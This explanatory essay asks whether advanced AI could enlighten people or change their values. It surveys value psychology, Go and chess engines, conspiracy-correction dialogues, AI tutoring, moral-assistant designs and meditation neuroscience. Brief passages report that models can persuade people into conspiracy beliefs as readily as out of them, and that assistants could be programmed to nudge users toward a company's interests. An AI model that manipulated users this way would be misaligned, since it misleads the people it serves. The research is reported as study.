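# Human enlightenment and changing values as a possible result of advanced AI

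## What enlightenment and value change mean here

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including science and philosophy. It may change how people think and feel as well as their circumstances. With its help, people could understand far more than they do now, reason better about ethics, suffer less, or reach states of mind that only experienced meditators now report. Some writers use "enlightenment" for one or another of these changes. Any of them might also change what people care about, and philosophers disagree about how to judge such a change.

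Anna, an imaginary trial lawyer, is forty and wants to become a partner in her firm, be admired by her colleagues, and win a long quarrel with her brother over their father's house. She begins to consult an AI adviser most evenings, at first about her cases and then about everything else. She also takes an AI-developed treatment that quiets the anxious self-talk that used to keep her awake. At fifty she sleeps well, knows a good deal of history and medicine, and is rarely afraid. She has turned down the partnership and let her brother have the house. She remembers her old ambitions well but cannot see the point of them.

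Has Anna learned something, has the technology improved her, or has someone with different aims replaced her? Anna is content with the result, but her approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same ten years also shaped her judgment.

### Two senses of enlightenment

"Enlightenment" has two rather different meanings here. Intellectual enlightenment is a large gain in a person's or a society's understanding of the world, of itself and of ethics. The name recalls the European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries. Awakening, the contemplative meaning, is a lasting change in the sense of self that, according to those who teach it, greatly reduces suffering. The Buddhist term is *bodhi*, from a root that means "to awaken", and the 19th-century philologist Max Müller popularised "enlightenment" as its English translation.

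Either can occur without the other. A cosmologist may understand the early universe and still envy a rival, and a nun whose teachers consider her awakened may still believe that the sun goes round the earth. The same may be true on a larger scale. In *How AI could usher in The New Enlightenment*, an optimistic essay on the site Freethink, the technology writer Peter Leyden expects AI to expand human knowledge enormously, but also remarks that people today think, feel and act much as they did during the first Enlightenment. If he is right, some 250 years of science have changed emotional life very little.

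Buddhist traditions disagree about what awakening is. Davis and Vago (2013), in *Can enlightenment be traced to specific neural correlates, cognition, or behavior?*, call "enlightenment" too imprecise for scientists to study unless they first pick a tradition. In the school of the Burmese teacher Mahasi Sayadaw, the practitioner passes through a moment without thought or feeling, in which all phenomena cease, and afterwards recognises every thought and feeling as stress. Some Tibetan schools teach nearly the opposite, that an awakened mind sees all phenomena as already beyond suffering. Teachers judge students' claims to awakening by their history of practice, how they describe the experience and how they later behave. Even neighbouring Burmese schools dispute which states are awakening and which are only deep concentration.

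Modern secular teachers keep the claim about the self without the cosmology. The neuroscientist Sam Harris holds, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Waking Up*, that the feeling of an "I" inside the head is an illusion and the primary cause of human suffering. In his view, meditation can extinguish the illusion, which leads to more compassionate conduct and to well-being that does not depend on circumstances. Researchers who study advanced meditators prefer the more neutral term "endpoints". The review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* (2025) includes among these non-dual awareness, in which the felt division between self and world disappears, and temporary cessations of consciousness. *Toward a Unified Model of Advanced Meditation* (2025) adds the end of suffering and the growth of "pro-social qualities".

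Accounts like these combine a claim about experience (the sense of self changes and suffering falls) with a claim about values (the person comes to care more about others). The first could be true without the second, since someone who suffers less may mind less about everything. Whether the new values are better also depends on who is judging. The philosopher John Danaher, drawing on Owen Flanagan's comparative work, points out in *Axiological Futurism* (2021) that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the worth of the individual self and of righteous anger, while Western liberal communities embrace both. Monks in a Burmese monastery would see Anna's surrender of the house as progress, while colleagues at her old law firm might see it as a lack of self-respect.

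### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A person's values are what she cares about for its own sake and would act on, as distinct from her passing wants and her beliefs about facts. Observers can easily mistake other changes for value change, because they see only that she now behaves differently, and at least four different changes could explain that.

Some of the change in Anna is in her factual beliefs. She always minded causing pain, but she ate fish because she thought they felt nothing. She stopped when her adviser showed her evidence that they feel pain. Some of the change is in her means to an old end. She still wants a secure old age, but now relies on a pension fund for it instead of a partner's salary. A change in how she ranks her old values goes deeper. At forty she cared about her work and her friends, and missed a friend's wedding for a trial. At fifty she still cares about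 both, but would miss the trial for the wedding. Finally, some of her ends are new. She now values silence for its own sake, though it never interested her before. An old end can also disappear, as her wish for admiration has.

Rough tests help to tell these apart. If Anna would go back to eating fish after learning that the evidence about them was mistaken, only a belief had changed. The second test is whether she would welcome her colleagues' admiration if it took no time or effort to win. If she would, she only ranks it lower than before; if she wouldn't care about it, she has lost an end. New beliefs and new means leave values unchanged, whereas a new ranking and new ends both count as value change.

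These kinds of change are not always easy to tell apart. Danaher lists three ways in which a system of values can change: people add or drop goods, re-rank the existing ones, or widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count. Widening the circle complicates the fish example, because Anna might have known for years that fish feel pain and only recently come to think that their pain matters. She would then eat the same dinner as if she had just learned that they feel pain. People may also keep an abstract value, such as justice, but change their concrete idea of it to include, for example, progressive taxation. It is unclear whether they then have a new end or a better understanding of the old one.

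Learning does not fully explain how Anna has changed by fifty, because her aims have changed as well as her beliefs and the means she uses. To say that she has improved, we need a standard by which her present aims are better than her former ones, and to say that someone else has replaced her, we need a view of how much change a person can survive. It also matters whether the process that changed her respected her capacity to direct it or bypassed that capacity.

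### Schwartz's circle

Detecting value change in an experiment requires a way to measure values. Many psychologists use the theory of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Schwartz derives ten values from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another and their groups' need to survive. The ten values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it.

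| Side of the circle | Values | What each aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of people one knows |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Respect for inherited customs; restraint towards others; safety and stability |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control; success by social standards |
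| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction | Novelty and challenge; independent thought and action |

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, while opposite values conflict. Someone who pursues her own success, for example, is likely to get in the way of people who need her help. The theory therefore predicts that if an attitude is linked most strongly to one value, its links to the others will weaken step by step round the circle in both directions. Among more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3, Schwartz found that those who gave weight to tradition and conformity tended to disagree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave weight to universalism and hedonism tended to agree. Samples from 67 nations fit the same structure, although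 individuals rank the values very differently. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the survey lacked, but no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

Experimenters can use the circle to check whether a treatment has really changed people's values. If people care more about universalism, they should care less about power, which sits on the opposite side. A rise in all ten values at once would suggest that people had only changed how they fill in questionnaires. However, the circle ranks goals without showing whether people hold them for their own sake. It also covers only values that all cultures recognise, so it has no obvious place for Anna's love of silence, though it would register her new preference for weddings over trials.

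A measure also needs a baseline, because Anna would probably have changed somewhat without AI. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), based on a 12-year panel study, cites a review by Schwartz in which older people gave more weight to conservation and self-transcendence and less to openness and self-enhancement. Fading ambition and growing concern for others are therefore roughly what we would expect from another decade of life, though surveys taken at a single time cannot separate the effect of age from that of generation. Circumstances also change values. People generally place more importance on values they can easily attain, but Schwartz points out that they care less about power and security once they have them. An AI economy that made everyone rich and safe could therefore change people's values considerably without enlightening anyone.

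We know less about how much people change in an ordinary decade than one well-known study suggests. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported that they had changed a lot in the past ten years but expected to change little in the next ten. However, the study compared some people's predictions with other people's memories. A British Psychological Society commentary objects that it did not follow the same people over time, so part of the gap may come from faulty recollection. Studies that follow the same people are better evidence. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used long-running German panels and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

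### From Kissinger's worry to a "new enlightenment"

The idea that AI might alter values as well as jobs or weapons reached a wide public in June 2018, when the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger published *How the Enlightenment Ends* in The Atlantic. One of the three dangers he listed was that AI, while achieving the goals people set for it, "may change human thought processes and human values". His example was the board game Go, which people had played both to win and to learn strategies that might be useful elsewhere in life. A program designed only to win then beat the champions, and in Kissinger's view this changed the nature of the game. He also asked whether children should learn their values from conversation with "untethered algorithms". The essay offers little evidence beyond Go for its claim about civilisation, but it does describe how AI could lead people away from enlightenment,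 if they adopt the narrow aim of a machine that outperforms them.

Kissinger returned to the subject with two co-authors in *The Metamorphosis* (2019), which suggests that the ultimate effect of many separate AI projects may be "the transformation of human reasoning and decision making". Danaher turned this kind of worry into a research programme called axiological futurism (axiology is the theory of value), which systematically studies how the values of future civilisations might change. Danaher complains that people who forecast technology often assume great technical change and almost no change in values. Both new arguments and new material conditions can change values. Danaher suspects, for instance, that the legal abolition of slavery came after industrialisation had begun partly because machines had removed some of the need for forced labour.

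Danaher's own model, which he calls informed speculation, places societies in a triangle according to how much they rely on individual, collective or machine intelligence. Relying on individual intelligence favours self-determination and responsibility, while relying on collective intelligence favours solidarity. Where machines do the important thinking, he predicts that people will value leisure, play and abundance, and think less highly of human intelligence. People in such a society need not be enlightened in either sense.

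More hopeful discussion appeared in 2025 and 2026. In an essay for Freethink, Leyden compares AI with the steam engine and expects new economic and political institutions to follow, which would be enlightenment only in the intellectual sense. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to describing an awakening when he forecasts that AI-driven neuroscience could improve everyday experience. In a reply to talk of a "second Enlightenment", excerpted by the blog Delight Springs as *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025), a historian objects that readers of a book follow its lead and put their own convictions at risk, whereas users of AI direct the conversation according to their own interests. This objection matters for Anna, because it is harder to credit her adviser with teaching her what to want if it only answered the questions she thought to ask.

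In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, the journalist Robert Wright argues that people need enlightenment to handle AI safely, rather than treating enlightenment as a result of AI. His meaning is closer to the Buddhist idea than the 18th-century one. He describes "clarity of perception and thought" and the ability to see the world from outside one's own perspective. An 18th-century philosopher could have accepted much of this, which suggests that both senses of enlightenment include correcting one's own biases.

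The hopes and the fears both rest on three claims: AI changes human minds, the changed minds hold different values, and those values shape the long-term future. Experiments can test the first two, at least on a small scale, but the third rests on argument. Buhler (2023), in *Predicting what future people value*, calls the values of future agents a crucial factor in long-term outcomes, and rejects both the view that those values will resemble today's and the view that nobody can predict them. Any of the three steps can fail. AI may teach people facts without changing their goals, as with Anna and the fish. Or human values may change profoundly at a time when humans no longer make the important decisions, as in the machine-run corner of Danaher's triangle.

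## How AI could widen human understanding

An AI system can give people the right answers without improving their understanding, as calculators already do. A shopkeeper who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator gets the correct product, but her own arithmetic doesn't improve, because the machine has spared her the reasoning. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses this example to distinguish useful tools from enhancements, which change how a person's own mind or body works. Intellectual enlightenment requires enhancement in this sense, because better machines alone could give society better answers without people understanding any more than they do now.

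AI might improve people's understanding by explaining its discoveries, correcting false beliefs, tutoring, or helping them reason about ethics. The longest record for studying these effects comes from board games, where programs overtook the best human players years ago and archives hold every move of professional games.

### What Go and chess players learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to enclose territory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied how professionals played before and after the match. For each of 5.8 million moves made from 1950 to 2021, they used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning with what it would have been after KataGo's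 own choice. The quality of play hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other strong programs became available.

Professionals might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's best choice had also improved. Players replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, and they played moves 21 to 50 better, although nearly every game had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, historically new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards they scored only about 0.09 points lower, which suggests that players had learned which experiments were worth making.

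This compares two periods without a control group of professionals whom the programs had not reached, so other changes in the same years may have contributed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that one change in style began earlier. They measured how far the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. In professional games this "tension" held fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, climbed from about 2008, peaked in 2016–19 and then settled at a high level. They connect the early rise with programs such as Crazy Stone, but the dates alone cannot show that professionals learned from programs they could still beat. Professionals have learned to enter complicated positions, and their recent games resemble the engines' games more closely. But they still manage these positions less well than the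 engines do. Their error rates in balanced positions climb steadily through the late middle game, while the engines' seem to stay low.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representation of the board for patterns that corresponded to ideas it used in choosing moves. They kept the ideas that a second AI agent could learn from examples, and picked positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters solved puzzles from these positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

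All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each stage contained only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle, and some of the later puzzles may have been easier. In one early puzzle, one grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's solution first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position around Black's king, then brought it back to that square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After studying such solutions, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles on this idea, up from none of four.

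The lesson did not succeed in teaching another idea, which was to favor space and active pieces over winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Participants often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because older strategies came to mind more easily.

These players learned about means rather than ends. A safe king and an extra pawn matter in chess because they help a player win, and the grandmasters still wanted to win. Lee Sedol's case suggests that superhuman programs can also affect what people care about. After his defeat, he said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he must study Go more. He retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player would now face an opponent nobody could beat. One champion's decision is weak evidence,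 but it is closer to what Kissinger feared for Go than any change in the quality of moves.

Because professionals study for a living, amateurs better show what happens when a superhuman teacher is merely available. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 players for more than five years on the chess site Lichess, which offers free AI analysis of finished games. Players who used it appeared to improve, but keener players used it more and would have improved anyway. Once Riedl and Bogert accounted for this, the average effect on learning disappeared. Stronger players used the analysis more often and more effectively, so the gap in skill widened. Riedl and Bogert also treated 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments, and concluded that AI feedback made players' strategies more alike. This is compatible with the novelty in professional Go, since many players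 can adopt the same new move.

### When an answer becomes understanding

Go players had to work out for themselves why AlphaGo's moves were good, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions models that can now explain their choices in English. These explanations will matter more as AI makes discoveries outside games.

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. If an electricity company wants to connect every village in a region, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that leaves no village out. Since the 1990s researchers had known a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it depended on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a method without random choices could be as fast. The new method is, and the three researchers wrote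 that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

When the model first produced those ideas, nobody understood them. Someone who reads the announcement learns that a fast method exists, but has to take the researchers' word for it. Someone who checks the proof line by line knows that it is correct, but a proof-checking program could confirm that too, and a person can follow every line without seeing why the argument works. A person who understands the method can also say which step would fail if one of its assumptions changed, and can try the central idea on a different problem.

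By this standard, simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than verifying it, because it is hard to shorten a proof well without knowing which parts are essential. Khanna, Putterman and Song probably understood the result by the time they posted it, even though they had not discovered its main ideas, just as almost everyone who understands Pythagoras's theorem learned it from someone else. The Go and chess researchers used much the same standard when they looked for good moves in positions that the players could not have memorised.

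People need time to digest a result, however, and AI systems may produce results faster than specialists can simplify them. Mathematicians could accumulate proofs that they know are correct but cannot explain. A model might also write the simpler explanation, but somebody would still have to work through it, and people have less reason to do so when the model can apply the result without them. Even a well-digested result reaches few people. Most of the villagers will get the cable without ever hearing of the algorithm or understanding any more than they did before.

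### Correcting false beliefs

Conversations that correct a mistake can reach far more people than a new theorem. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

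The model probably succeeded because it could answer each person's own reasons. The writer of a leaflet about the attacks of 11 September 2001 has to guess why readers suspect a plot. If a believer types that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel, the model can explain that the steel did not have to melt, because it loses much of its strength at lower temperatures. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by about the same amount, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than any special trust in machines.

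Most believers still believe after a 20% fall, and the same method can also increase belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less persuasive in arguing for the conspiracies. Whether such conversations enlighten anyone therefore depends heavily on how the people running the model instruct it.

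Correcting a belief is also different from changing values. A former believer may act differently but still care about the same things, as Anna did after she learned that fish feel pain. Chatbots can shift moral judgments too, but these experiments concerned facts.

### Tutoring and lost skill

A tutor has to build skills as well as convey facts. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another through an AI tutor at home. The median gain on tests taken right after each lesson was more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. The instructors had given the model worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time, so that students had to attempt the next step themselves.

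Students with an ordinary chatbot can skip that attempt. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. A standard chat interface to GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints designed by teachers raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students from the chat group scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had AI. Students from the hint group scored about the same as those classmates, so the more careful design removed the harm but produced no clear gain.

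AI can also hinder adults' learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not reliably faster, and averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

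Skills that people already have may also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

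The studies differ in quality, but together they suggest that how well people perform with AI is a poor guide to what they understand. This is likely because people learn by trying to recall what they know and correcting their mistakes, and they do less of both when a system supplies the answer. This also fits the Lichess data, in which access to analysis alone did not help the average player.

How much it matters if people lose a skill to AI depends on the skill. Few people miss doing long division now that calculators do it, but doctors still need to recognize disease when an AI system fails or is unavailable. Ethical judgment is harder to hand over than either, because somebody has to decide what the AI should aim for.

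### Three designs for a moral assistant

A moral assistant is an AI system meant to help people reason or act more ethically. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) arranges philosophers' proposals for such systems by how much of the deliberation they leave to the user. Suppose Anna, who still wants to become a partner at her firm, tries three such assistants. She has noticed that Martin, a senior partner, bills clients for hours that nobody worked. Martin gave Anna her first big case and will vote on her promotion. If she reports him, she may lose both the vote and her job.

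The simplest assistant gives a verdict. Anna describes the situation, and it tells her to report Martin to the firm's ethics committee by Friday. If the advice is good, the clients get their money back. But the designers had to build some moral theory into the system, and neither philosophers nor cultures agree on one. Galatolo and colleagues also share earlier critics' worry that people who rely on such verdicts will let their moral faculties waste away. If a colleague asked Anna why reporting was right, she could only cite the assistant. When the stakes are high and the right answer is clear, it is fair to reply that the clients care about their money and not about Anna's moral development. But that reply defends the assistant as a tool, like the calculator, and not as a source of understanding.

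Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), proposed an assistant that applies the user's own principles. Anna has told it that honesty towards clients comes before loyalty to colleagues, and loyalty before her career. The assistant combines this ranking with more facts than she could gather herself, such as her profession's rules and how similar cases have ended. It advises her to copy the records before reporting Martin. Erler and Müller describe related proposals in which the system would also monitor her body and surroundings, and might warn her that she is too tired to decide well tonight.

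If Anna had ranked loyalty first, the assistant might have helped her to keep quiet with a clear conscience. Galatolo and colleagues object that such a system can become an echo chamber, since it holds people to principles they already accept, good or bad. Giubilini and Savulescu agree that there must be limits on which principles users may enter. A wish to maximise suffering would be an obvious one to exclude. But whoever sets these limits takes a moral position, which brings back the disagreement about moral theories. Anna also still receives a conclusion she did not reach herself.

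In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that would question Anna instead. It might ask what she owes a client who will never find out, and whether she would keep quiet if Martin had no vote on her promotion. Anna has been telling herself that she is waiting for better evidence. The second question makes her see that she has enough evidence and is really waiting for the promotion. She reports Martin and can explain why. The assistant leaves the decision to her, so she could equally have chosen to confront him first.

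This design exercises Anna's judgment but also depends on how good that judgment already is. As a trial lawyer, she can argue well for almost anything, including staying silent, and the clients keep paying while she reflects. The choice of questions can also influence her. She might have leaned the other way if the assistant had asked about Martin's children instead of his clients. Galatolo and colleagues favour the Socratic approach but criticise Lara and Deckers for not specifying what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow.

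Erler and Müller warn that a company might program any of these assistants to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. They suggest certifying assistants, perhaps with the help of moral experts, and having them justify every recommendation in detail. Anna could then at least argue with the reasoning, even if her assistant delivers verdicts.

### How language models score in the role

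Galatolo and colleagues built a test around the reasoning they think a moral assistant needs. The model has to work out what an abstract value, such as fairness, requires in a situation, and then judge whether the likely consequences of each action meet that requirement. In Anna's case, fairness might mean that clients should not pay for work they did not get, and the model would assess silence, a private confrontation and a formal report against that rule. Most earlier tests scored only the final verdict, so a model could do well by matching a familiar pattern. Openly available models varied considerably on this test, and their persistent weakness was abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible reading of a case when the premises do not settle it. The researchers did not test closed models, which include the strongest systems.

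In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. They told each model to play four kinds of adviser: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor who weighs costs and principles, and a "virtue exemplar" who blends the other styles. The models then responded to six dilemmas. In one, which is close to Anna's, an employee discovers fraud at work and fears losing the job. Coders rated the conversations from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and constructive challenge.

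| Adviser | Average rating (out of 7) | Evenness across the six qualities (maximum 1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |

The virtue exemplar came first because Wu and colleagues multiplied the average rating by the measure of evenness. On the plain average, the Socratic questioner leads and the virtue exemplar is third. The rating scale also reflects a particular view of what a good assistant is. One of the six qualities is neutrality about values, so an adviser who tells the user what is right scores lower even if the advice is sound. The principal researcher rated most of the conversations alone, and nobody with a real dilemma took part. The scores therefore show how well the models kept to a style of advice that the researchers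 approve of. To find out whether moral assistants widen understanding, someone would have to take the assistant away and see how people reason without it, as Bastani and colleagues did in mathematics.

### Information and wisdom

Some religious writers doubt that any of this would make people wise. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters welcomes greater intelligence, human or artificial, but argues that it provides no moral guidance and can serve evil as easily as good. For Peters the highest good is love of God and neighbour, which intelligent people have no more of than others. Peters also thinks that virtue requires a person's own willing effort, so technology cannot supply it. Pope Leo XIV makes a related point in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that the Vatican released in May 2026. Arianna Huffington, in *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity*, quotes the pope's remark that language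 models lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" that people need to grow in wisdom.

The experiments on games, conspiracy theories and tutoring don't refute this, because they measured only skill and belief. A grandmaster who learns to solve more puzzles may not become any kinder.

The best reply accepts that information is not wisdom but adds that wise people need information. A loving father who doesn't know whether his child's fever is dangerous may harm the child by misjudging it. A helper also need not have the quality it helps someone develop. People have become more patient after keeping a diary, for example. Huffington agrees that AI lacks wisdom, but imagines an assistant that would ask users whether a reaction came from fear or resentment, and would sometimes tell them to close the laptop and seek out friends, prayer or solitude. Such an assistant would leave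 the effort to the person, as Peters thinks it should.

Huffington runs a company that sells behaviour-change technology, and the essay describes her hopes and reports no trial. Even a well-built assistant might not find many users. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, answers that challenged the user more tended to get lower ratings for building a relationship. On Lichess, the players who made good use of free analysis were mostly already keen and skilled. An assistant that questions people's motives may likewise attract people who already examine their own, while everyone else chooses an assistant that agrees with them.

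## How AI-driven neuroscience could change everyday experience

A tutor or moral assistant improves people's minds only by getting them to think. Neuroscience might change experience more directly, as Anna's treatment did when it quieted the self-talk that kept her awake. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most explicit forecast of this kind by the head of an AI company. He guesses that AI could compress a century of progress in neuroscience into five to ten years. Doctors could then cure most mental illness, and people could get rid of everyday troubles such as a short temper or poor concentration. He also thinks extraordinary moments of inspiration, compassion or meditative peace could make up more of people's lives.

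### The argument and the guesses

The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He expects it to advance neuroscience in four ways, any of which could have led to Anna's treatment. Molecular biology might produce a drug that calms her without making her drowsy. Finer instruments might pick out the neurons that keep her awake and change how they fire, as researchers can already do with light in animals. Computational neuroscience, which studies the brain as a network that learns, might explain why her worry leads to more worry. An AI coach might help her keep up the exercises a psychologist would give her.

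Amodei bases this timetable on an argument about how biology advances. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talented researchers limits the pace of discovery, millions of AI researchers might make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because experiments on living things take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

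He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience because that field also advances through new tools. The reasoning is plausible for discovering how neurons work. The step from there to cures is a guess, as he acknowledges, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

He bases his claim about extraordinary moments on different evidence. Some people have many such moments and others few, and drugs can sometimes trigger them, so he infers that the range of possible experience is very wide. Human brains can therefore produce these states, but a brain that produced them often might lose something else, such as the ability to worry about an important deadline.

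AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, one of the abilities on his list, as with the new method for minimum spanning trees. Published results in psychiatry are far more modest. Many are tests of chatbots, which belong to the behavioural route, or small studies of brain stimulation. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the earlier forecast as a dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks of AI, so the forecast depends on managing those risks as well as on neuroscience.

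### What happens in deep meditation

Experienced meditators are the best evidence that people can reach such states without drugs. Buddhist texts describe eight states of deep absorption called *jhana*. The early states bring joy and bliss. In the later ones, the senses and thoughts fade, and practitioners describe a boundless awareness with almost nothing in it.

Research began with individual practitioners. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013) reported less activity during jhana in brain regions that handle sight, hearing and language, which fits the meditator's report that the outside world dims and inner speech fades. The first brain-imaging study of a group, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025), scanned 20 experts who had practised for an average of about 20,500 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time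 work. The meditators moved through the eight states in the scanner, pressed a button at each transition and later rated their experience. For comparison, they also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the events of the past week.

During jhana, activity at neighbouring points was less synchronised in the front of the brain, which helps control thought and maintain an inner narrative. It was more synchronised towards the back, in regions that handle vision and bodily sensation, especially in the deepest states. These changes varied with the meditators' ratings of how stable their attention was, so the reports do correspond to brain activity.

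The scans provide less evidence about suffering. Yang and colleagues compared the meditators' brain patterns with maps compiled from thousands of other people's scans. The meditators' patterns resembled maps for attention and differed from maps for fear, stress and loss. But the same brain region can take part in many mental processes, so a pattern unlike the usual one for fear is only indirect evidence that someone is unafraid. Yang and colleagues also found that brain-wide patterns of activity weakened, which contradicted an earlier study of a single meditator, so results from one gifted practitioner may not hold even for other experts.

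In a rarer state, which researchers call extended cessation, a meditator chooses to lose all experience for a time and then returns. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) describes scans of three men who said they could do this. The least practised had meditated for about 9,000 hours and the most practised for at least 35,000. Before each of three sessions, they set an intention to return after about 15 minutes. Afterwards they described typical effects such as vivid senses, lasting peace and a wish for solitude.

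Local synchrony fell in regions of the men's brains involved in memory and in judging what matters, but it rose in the visual cortex, which is odd because the men say they saw nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that the visual regions kept working but had become disconnected from the systems that turn their activity into experience. They call this idea speculative. They also warn that synchrony does not directly show how active a region is, and this caution applies equally to their work on jhana. They cannot explain how someone without any experience knows when to come back.

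Studies of cessations that last only moments have similar limits. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports the electrical activity of one expert meditator's brain around such events. A later case study, *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026), offers its results only as a source of hypotheses.

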